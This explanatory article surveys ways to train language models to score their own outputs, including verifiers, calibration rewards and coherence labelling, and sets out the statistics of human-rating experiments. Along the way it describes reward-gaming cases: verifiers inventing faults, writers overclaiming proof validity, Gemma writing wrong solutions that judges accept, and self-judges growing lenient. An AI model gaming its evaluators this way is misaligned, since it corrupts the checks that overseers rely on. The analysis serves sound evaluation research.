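Many proofs have no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used mathematicians' judgement instead. A model wrote proofs for competition problems, and experts gave each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was

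1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A verifier can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it describes a fault that isn't there. The experts therefore scored the verifier's criticisms as well, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those scores and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its criticism. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so the real improvement may be smaller.

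The model that wrote the proofs was a poor judge of them at first. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found errors. The researchers changed this with a reward for accurate self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 · *s* + 0.24 · (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) · *m*

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the writer's score for its own proof, and *m* is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the writer justified that score. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. The table gives the reward when the justification is perfect (*m* = 1).

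| Verifier's score | Self-score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer that can't find a valid proof gets the highest reward by reporting the failure. It gains nothing by failing on purpose, because a valid proof earns a reward of at least 0.76.

The top two rows also show that the reward can favor a wrong self-score when the verifier misses an error in the proof. A writer that detects the error and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that claims a perfect proof earns 1. Because the reward ties the self-score to the verifier's score, only the experts' scores keep this process tied to validity.

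Expert scoring became slower as the proofs improved and their errors became harder to see. The researchers gradually automated it by running the verifier many times on each proof and using further checks to test any fault it reported. A proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed criticisms, or 1 if no run found a genuine fault. The researchers sent doubtful cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring completely. Shao and colleagues say its scores agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

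For the final test, a single model both wrote and scored proofs for recent competitions. It began with 64 proofs per problem, assessed each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the proofs it had scored highest. The model fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 of the model's checks.

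This is good evidence that a model can learn to recognise valid reasoning in its own work, because people graded the result and there was often no final answer to match. But it covers only 24 problems from three competitions, and it doesn't separate the effect of the self-assessment reward from the effect of the enormous amount of computation. Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar meta-verifier on their own problems, using GPT-5.2 instead of a model trained on experts' scores, and saw little effect. The original meta-verifier may have worked because of those scores.

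Mathematicians also agree fairly well on what counts as a valid proof. The experts who rated everyday arguments agreed much less, so a verifier for such arguments would have a less consistent target.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with each answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses this reward:

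reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions.

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being correct. The table shows the model's reward for a correct answer, for an incorrect one, and on average, at three levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | If correct | If wrong | Average |
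|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If an answer has a true chance *p* of being correct and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so accurate confidence always gets the highest reward. The first term grows with *p*, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct.

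Other scoring rules don't necessarily have this second property. The logarithmic rule replaces the squared penalty with the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A model that has a 50% chance of being correct and states 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy with the new reward was 62.1%, about the same as the 63.0% from ordinary reinforcement learning. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. On six datasets that the model hadn't trained on, the gap was still large at 0.21, but well below the 0.46 after ordinary training.

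For selecting candidates, the order of the scores matters more. After ordinary training, a correct answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence. After RLCR, the correct answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time. The average probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no confidence training, did slightly better at 72%, but RLCR did better on the unfamiliar datasets, at 68% against 60%. These figures compare answers to different questions, so part of the result could come from recognising which questions are hard. However, the researchers report that using the stated confidence to choose among several answers to one question improved accuracy.

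The method requires an answer key to supply *c*. If a developer used the majority answer instead, the model would learn to state the chance that its answer matched the majority. A collapsed model that gave the same answer to every problem could then state 100% confidence and earn the full reward. For the bus arguments, *c* could be whether a panel of readers accepted the argument, but the developer would have to pay for the panel.

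### Finding a coherent set of labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) needs no labels from people. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label thousands of examples, such as solutions that could be true or false, and look for the set of labels that fits together best. They then train the model on those labels. The quality of a set *D* is

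*U*(*D*) = α · Σ log *p*(label *i* | example *i* and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest. Suppose four maths solutions are accurately labelled as correct or incorrect, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after reading the other three. The sum is 4 · log 0.9 = −0.42. Labels assigned by coin toss might get probabilities of about 0.5, which would make the sum about −2.77. Accurate labels are therefore easier to predict from one another, provided the model has some idea of what makes a solution correct.

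The labels can fit together even better if they are all "true". If the model predicts each "true" with probability 0.95, the log-probabilities sum to −0.21. The count of contradictions is meant to prevent this. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be true if they end in different numbers, and two responses can't each be better than the other.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the researchers search step by step.

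1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If two labels contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and keep the pair that gives the highest *U*.
4. Keep the new set if *U* has risen. If it has fallen, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

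Later steps can change an example's label, so early mistakes needn't last. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

The third step does more to prevent contradictions than the formula suggests. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so removing one raises *U* by 2. At the starting value of α = 50, raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 has about the same effect. Maximising *U* without this repair step left many contradictions in place.

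Llama models trained on ICM's labels were about as accurate as models trained on the correct labels at judging maths solutions and on TruthfulQA. They beat models trained on human labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Each human training label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four, so this result shows that ICM's labels were less noisy than a single crowd worker's. Another task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man. Human labels would have been a poor guide there, since five annotators were right about 60% of the time and ICM 80%.

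Anthropic's models gave similar results. A reward model trained on ICM labels scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the first reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the second, though another reward model, rather than people, chose the winners.

Wen and colleagues also show how ICM fails. They made pairs of poems and labelled the one that mentioned the sun as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because coherence can't recover a standard that the model doesn't already associate with the task.

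A more serious failure would be a coherent set of labels for the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues about earlier methods of this kind, which says that many prominent features other than truth can satisfy simple consistency rules. Wen and colleagues hope that predictability will single out the right feature, but it might not do so for validity. Models often confuse an argument's validity with the believability of its conclusion. If ICM labelled syllogisms by believability, each label would be easy to predict from the others, and the labels would satisfy a rule against contradictions.

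One of the researchers' own tests adds to this worry. They made a set of labels with the same share of mistakes as ICM's, but placed the mistakes at random. Models learned less from these labels than from ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are also the ones the model would be least likely to notice.

### Learning from other models

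A second model might notice them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, have three small models from different companies answer each maths question in turn. Every model sees the answers before its own, so the last one can draw on all of them, and the researchers treat its answer as the reference. For each earlier answer, they calculate how much it helps to predict the reference:

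*r* = log *p*(reference | question, answer) − log *p*(reference | question)

The model that wrote the answer computes both probabilities, then trains on that answer with a weight of σ(−*r*/3), where σ is the logistic function, as in DPO. An answer with *r* = 6 gets a weight of 0.12, and one with *r* = −3 gets 0.73. The last model trains on the reference at full weight.

These weights give the strongest reinforcement to answers that point away from the reference. The researchers argue that a model out of line with the group should change more, but this reasoning is doubtful because training on an answer makes the model more likely to repeat it. The random order of the models could offset this effect, because the order changes with every pass through the data and each model sometimes comes last.

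The method did better than two simpler ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy for the three models, in percentage points.

| Test | Peer-predictive training | Training on own answers | Training on majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq | +3.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| MATH-500 (numeric) | +2.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| MultiArith | +4.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

These gains are small, and most of them came in the first few of five passes. The models also trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, so the results don't show whether they would do better on new questions. A run with random weights would help show whether the formula matters or the models mainly benefit from seeing one another's answers.

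Other models can only correct mistakes that they don't share. Feng and colleagues cite *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu and colleagues, 2025), which found that checking helps less when the checker resembles the model that wrote the answer. In the earlier example, adding a second, equally good judge with independent mistakes raised validity from 54% to 67%. If the second judge instead passes 70% of the invalid candidates that the first passed and 20% of the others, it still passes 40% of invalid candidates overall, the same as the first, but adding it leaves validity at 54%.

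A developer who tested each judge separately would find them equally accurate and miss the problem. Training can also make the problem worse. For example, Gemma learned to write wrong solutions that both it and Qwen judged correct.

### Checking the logic with software

Once an argument is in symbolic form, software can test its deductive validity exactly. The Argunauts project trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to put arguments into this form. In an example from its progress report, *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025), the model gets a text about American political fundraising groups and has to list the premises and the conclusion, write a logical formula for each, and add any premise needed to connect them. A program then checks that the formulas are well formed, the conclusion follows, and no premise is unnecessary.

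The project uses about 40 such pass-or-fail checks, which also produce specific error messages. The model can learn from them even when every candidate is wrong. For example, if it answers 8 × 7 with "57", "65" and "Yes", none is correct, but adding an instruction to give a number makes "65" better than "Yes", and DPO can train on that pair.

At first, the model could not reconstruct arguments either informally or formally. It learned to do so informally by about the fourth round of training and formally by about the twentieth, but it never learned to combine a formal reconstruction with a matching annotation of the source text.

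These checks cover validity only in the logician's sense, and a model can satisfy them very easily. Here is a free-bus argument in the required form:

1. Free buses would reduce traffic. (*p*)
2. If free buses would reduce traffic, the city should make its buses free. (*p* → *q*)
3. Therefore, the city should make its buses free. (*q*)

The conclusion follows, and both premises are necessary, even if *p* stands for "The city's buses are green." A connecting premise can make any argument valid, so a reader still has to decide whether that premise is true.

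The program also can't check whether the formulas match the words. If the original text says that free buses would reduce traffic in the centre, and that the city should adopt whatever reduces traffic overall, a model could use one letter for both claims, and the formulas wouldn't show the difference. The project also scores qualities beyond strict correctness, including whether the premises fit the source text. Those scores may catch some of these mismatches, but they don't test whether the premises are true.

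The model's skill at the exercises didn't carry over well to conversation. The project's author gave the trained model a text that argues school uniforms reduce crime, citing mostly falls in assaults, robberies and other offences. The model first replied that the text contained no argument to map. It later supported the conclusion about crime with three premises about bullying and a sense of belonging, and ignored the crime figures. This shows how a model can learn the form of an argument without learning to judge which premises support the conclusion, but it is only one conversation with an unfinished model, and no one has rated the model's arguments systematically.

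### How much outside evidence each remedy needs

The table lists the remedies from the least outside evidence to the most.

| Work | What the score has to match | Outside evidence needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Other models' answers | Questions without answers |
| Wen and colleagues | The model's other labels | Unlabelled examples, a task description and a consistency rule |
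| *Argunauts Training Phase III* | The rules of logic | Source texts and about 40 programmed checks |
| Damani and colleagues | Correct answers | A known answer to every question |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Verdicts that software can check | Tasks with checkable results |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Correct answers and a better-informed verifier | A known answer and a worked solution to every problem |
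| Shao and colleagues | Expert judgement | Expert scores for proofs and for criticisms of proofs |

The order is approximate because the effort of obtaining each kind of evidence depends on the task. A known answer may be easy to find for a school maths problem but impossible to find for an ethics question. Some of the evidence is also needed mainly at the start. DeepSeek's experts did most of their scoring in the early rounds, and a verifier that has been trained on worked solutions no longer needs them.

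For the free-bus arguments, a developer has no answer key or worked solutions, and a logic checker would accept almost any argument with a suitable connecting premise. Coherent labels and other models would be easy to use, but both could favour arguments that only sound convincing. The remaining option is expert ratings. A few hundred improved Qwen's judgement, but a self-training loop would go through far more arguments than that. The developer would need some ratings anyway, to check whether an easier method had worked.

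## What can a small experiment show?

Suppose the developer trains a model on the arguments the model scored highest, then pays people to judge 50 of its arguments from before training and 50 from after. The raters call 20 of the first set valid (40%) and 25 of the second (50%). Samples this small often differ by that much even when the underlying rate is the same.

### How many outputs people need to rate

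If the true shares of valid outputs are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and people rate *n* separate outputs from each model, the standard error of the difference is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

With shares of 0.4 and 0.5 and *n* = 50, the standard error of the difference is 0.099. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about 19 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 29.

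Before collecting ratings, the developer can calculate the experiment's power, which is the probability of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of outputs needed per model is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 40% to 50%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 385 per set, and a slightly different version of the formula gives 388. Experts spent 5 to 15 minutes on each philosophical critique, and at that rate, rating both sets would take roughly 65 to 190 hours. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does these sample-size calculations.

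| Outputs rated per model | 95% interval | Power to detect 40% → 50% | Smallest rise from 40% detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±19 points | 17% | 27 points |
| 100 | ±14 points | 30% | 19 points |
| 200 | ±10 points | 52% | 14 points |
| 400 | ±7 points | 82% | 10 points |

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 50 outputs per model, a difference must be about 19 points to be significant, so an experiment that detects a true gain of 10 points will measure it as nearly twice as large. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn that underpowered experiments can also produce significant results in the wrong direction.

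Most human evaluations of generated text are too small to detect modest gains. Card and colleagues collected experiments from a 2019 conference and found that 69% used human ratings of 100 items or fewer, most often with three ratings per item. In their simulations with typical levels of noise, that design reliably detected only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 more recent papers and found a median of 170 rated samples. Only 9% of the papers reported any statistical measure of confidence, and none had used a power calculation to choose the sample size. The study of self-revised college essays began with 23 essays.

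The usual interval is also slightly too narrow in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracy and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained that accuracy 92.5% of the time. The worst case is when every output gets the same verdict. If none of 10 arguments is valid, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies certainty that the model never writes a valid one. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 28%.

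### Pairing outputs by prompt

Some claims are easier to argue for than others, so the developer should give both models the same prompts and compare their outputs on each prompt. Here is one way the two models' 20 and 25 valid arguments could be distributed across 50 shared prompts.

| | Untrained model's argument valid | Untrained model's argument invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained model's argument valid** | 16 | 9 |
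| **Trained model's argument invalid** | 4 | 21 |

Only the 13 prompts where the verdicts differ are evidence of which model is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, which gives (9 − 4)² / (9 + 4) = 1.9, below the 3.84 needed for significance. Pairing still narrows the interval from ±19 points to ±14. With the same pattern of verdicts, about 200 prompts would give 80% power to detect the 10-point rise, compared with 385 outputs per model without pairing.

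The saving depends on the correlation between the two models' verdicts across prompts, which is 0.49 in this table. If it were 0.2, the developer would need about 310 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that a prompt's difficulty affects both models, but random variation in sampling affects each one separately, so using one answer per prompt limits the correlation.

Sampling more answers to each prompt reduces the effect of luck in which answers are drawn. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (These figures should be about 12.9 and 6.8, because the example uses 1/9 as the variance of the differences between two sets of scores. If each set has variance 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, the differences have variance 1/12.) But people would have to rate every extra answer.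 If the number of ratings is fixed, a new prompt adds more information than another answer to an old one.

The same person should also rate both outputs for a prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found that professional translators differed in how harshly they marked the same translations. If a lenient rater rated more outputs from the trained model, that model would look better than it is.

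### Why 150 ratings are not 150 observations

Three people might rate each of 50 arguments, giving 150 ratings. They tend to agree about the same argument, so the second and third ratings tell the developer less than ratings of new arguments would. With *m* ratings per output and a correlation ρ between two people's ratings of the same output, the variance of the average is larger than for independent ratings by a factor of

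1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With three ratings per argument and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2, so the 150 ratings are equivalent to only 75 independent ones. Adding more raters for the same 50 arguments could raise this to at most 50 / 0.5 = 100.

The same formula applies to several outputs about one topic. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems and scored a model on each set. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual interval was almost the same width in both cases, and it contained the true score for only 51% of the ten-template sets. A developer who uses a hundred arguments about ten claims could likewise overestimate the precision of the result.

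Researchers disagree about whether to use a fixed number of ratings to cover more outputs or to rate each output more times. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per translation. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings of toxic and offensive text and found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few. With the total fixed, fewer items with more ratings each could work better.

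Riley and colleagues want to rank systems by average quality, where errors on individual outputs partly cancel out. Homan and colleagues test how closely a model predicts people's ratings, which is harder to measure when those ratings are noisy. A developer who wants to know whether average validity rose should therefore collect one rating for each of many outputs. Several ratings per output are more useful for testing whether self-scores match human judgement.

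### How unreliable raters hide agreement

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between outputs rather than from the raters' errors. It equals the expected correlation between two interchangeable raters. When both scores contain independent errors,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-scores × reliability of human ratings)

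Suppose a model's self-scores correlate at 0.6 with the average rating a very large panel would give. If the self-scores have no random error but a single person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation with that person's ratings is 0.6 × √(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.42. A developer who sees only the lower figure could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model is a poor judge.

That reliability is realistic. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports values from 0.49 to 0.55 for single ratings of model-written interpretations. Reliability can be much lower on other tasks, such as rating how safe a street looks, where *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports 0.14 for one person's rating.

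Averaging several people's ratings gives a more reliable measure of human judgement. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

| Raters per output | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
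| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The third column is the correlation that a perfect judge would reach, which is the square root of the second column. Many studies instead use the agreement between two people as the upper limit. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that this limit is generally too low. Two people with a reliability of 0.5 correlate at only 0.5 with each other because both make errors, while a perfect judge would correlate at 0.71 with either.

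A developer can estimate the true correlation by dividing 0.42 by 0.71, but this also widens the interval around it. Measured on 50 outputs, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.63. After the correction, the interval is 0.23 to 0.89, even if the developer knows the reliability exactly. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) makes such a calculation for ratings of work tasks and warns that it depends on assumptions about the errors. An especially important assumption here is that people's errors are independent of the model's. If both overrate fluent arguments, that assumption is false, and the correction will make a shared bias look like even closer agreement.

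Rater errors also shrink the apparent gain in validity. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts agreed on whether a sentence in a model-written argument contained an error 80% to 84% of the time. Two raters would agree about that often if each independently misjudged 10% of sentences. If raters also misjudged 10% of whole arguments, a true rise in validity from 40% to 50% would look like a rise from 42% to 50%, and the number of outputs needed per model would increase from 385 to about 605.

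### Four models to compare

A larger sample can't show what caused a gain. Training on almost any text can change a model's format and length, and some models improve even with random rewards. To isolate the effect of the self-scores, the developer needs to compare four models:

- the untrained model;
- one trained on randomly selected candidates;
- one trained on the candidates with the highest self-scores;
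- one trained on the candidates that people judged best.

The three trained models should use the same training prompts, the same pool of candidates and the same number of selected texts. The difference between random selection and self-selection then measures what the self-scores contributed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar baseline, measuring each selection method's gain over a random choice from the same eight responses.

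Human selection is a positive control, a condition in which we expect an effect. If it does no better than random selection, the candidates may have been too similar or the training set too small, and a failure of self-selection would then be weak evidence against the method. Human selection also takes the most labor, since people must judge every candidate for every training prompt. Different people should judge the final outputs, because the model trained on human selections could otherwise score higher by matching its raters' tastes.

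The final raters shouldn't know which model wrote an output, what score it received or how others rated it. One person judges all four outputs for a prompt, in random order. Several people should also rate a subset, so that the developer can estimate reliability. According to Epoch AI, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the philosophical critiques in LMCA.

The test prompts must be new, because a model can improve on its training prompts just by repeating what it learned there. Each should concern a different claim.

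The experiment should also control for length, because people and models often prefer longer answers. The judging prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tells the model to ignore length, but this may not remove the bias. It is safer to set the same narrow word range for every model and to select training texts of similar length in all three conditions.

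The original and updated judges should both score every test output. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's responses tend to receive consistently high scores as self-training continues. If the updated judge also scores the untrained model's outputs higher than the original judge does, it has become more lenient, because those texts haven't changed.

Finally, the developer should repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, because a single run can be misleading. For example, Gemma's approval of its own maths solutions rose in some runs and fell in others. More seeds require more computation but no more ratings, because people can judge about 17 outputs from each of three runs instead of 50 from one.

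*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If raters find a large difference between two batches of the untrained model's arguments, something is wrong with the procedure. The developer should also name the main comparison in advance, because four models form six pairs, and six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

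### Reading an invented result

The numbers below are invented. Each model wrote one argument for each of 50 new prompts, with three runs for each trained model. Self-scores are averages on the 0-to-9 scale. The updated judge is the model trained on self-selected candidates, and its scores are averaged over its three runs.

| Model (invented data) | Judged valid by people | Original judge's score | Updated judge's score | Average words |
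|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20 of 50 (40%) | 6.1 | 6.9 | 180 |
| Random selection | 23 of 50 (46%) | 6.3 | 7.0 | 176 |
| Self-selection | 25 of 50 (50%) | 7.4 | 8.3 | 183 |
| Human selection | 33 of 50 (66%) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 181 |

The Wilson interval for the untrained model's validity runs from 28% to 54%, so even the starting point is uncertain. The updated judge gives the untrained model's arguments 0.8 points more than the original judge did, entirely because it is more lenient.

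After training on randomly selected texts, the model's validity is 6 points higher than before. This may be chance or a side effect of fine-tuning. Without this comparison, researchers would have credited self-scores with the whole 10-point rise in the next row.

Self-selection's gain over random selection is 4 points, or two arguments. Suppose that on 8 prompts only the self-selection model gave a valid argument, and on 6 only the random-selection model did. The paired interval then runs from −11 to +19 points, so self-selection could have hurt, had no effect or helped a lot. Detecting a true 4-point gain with 80% power would take nearly 1,400 prompts at this rate of disagreement.

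If a developer used each model as its own judge, the average score would rise from 6.1 to 8.3. Under the original judge, it rises by only 1.3 points. The other 0.9 comes from the updated judge's leniency towards the new arguments. Length doesn't explain the 1.3-point rise, because all four models wrote about the same amount.

The model trained on human-selected arguments beats the one trained on randomly selected arguments by 20 points. If the verdicts favoured it on 14 prompts and the other model on 4, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only 3% of the time. The training method can therefore improve validity when the selection is good. The original judge still scores this model's arguments below those of the model trained on its own selections, even though people found this model's arguments valid more often.

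Showing that human selection works better than self-selection requires comparing the two directly. It isn't enough that only human selection significantly beat random selection. If 13 prompts favoured human selection and 5 favoured self-selection, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time even if each method were equally likely to win a prompt.

The experiment also hasn't shown that self-selection is useless. To support that claim, the developer would have to decide beforehand what gain is too small to matter, then collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger. An interval of ±5 points would require about 430 prompts.

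Fifty outputs are enough to measure score inflation, because the model and the human raters score the same texts. If both use a scale from 0 to 9, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average inflation is known to within 0.7 points. Fifty outputs will also usually include an example of a common fault. If 5% of a model's arguments contain an invented statistic, the chance of seeing at least one is 92%, although the rater still has to recognise it as invented.
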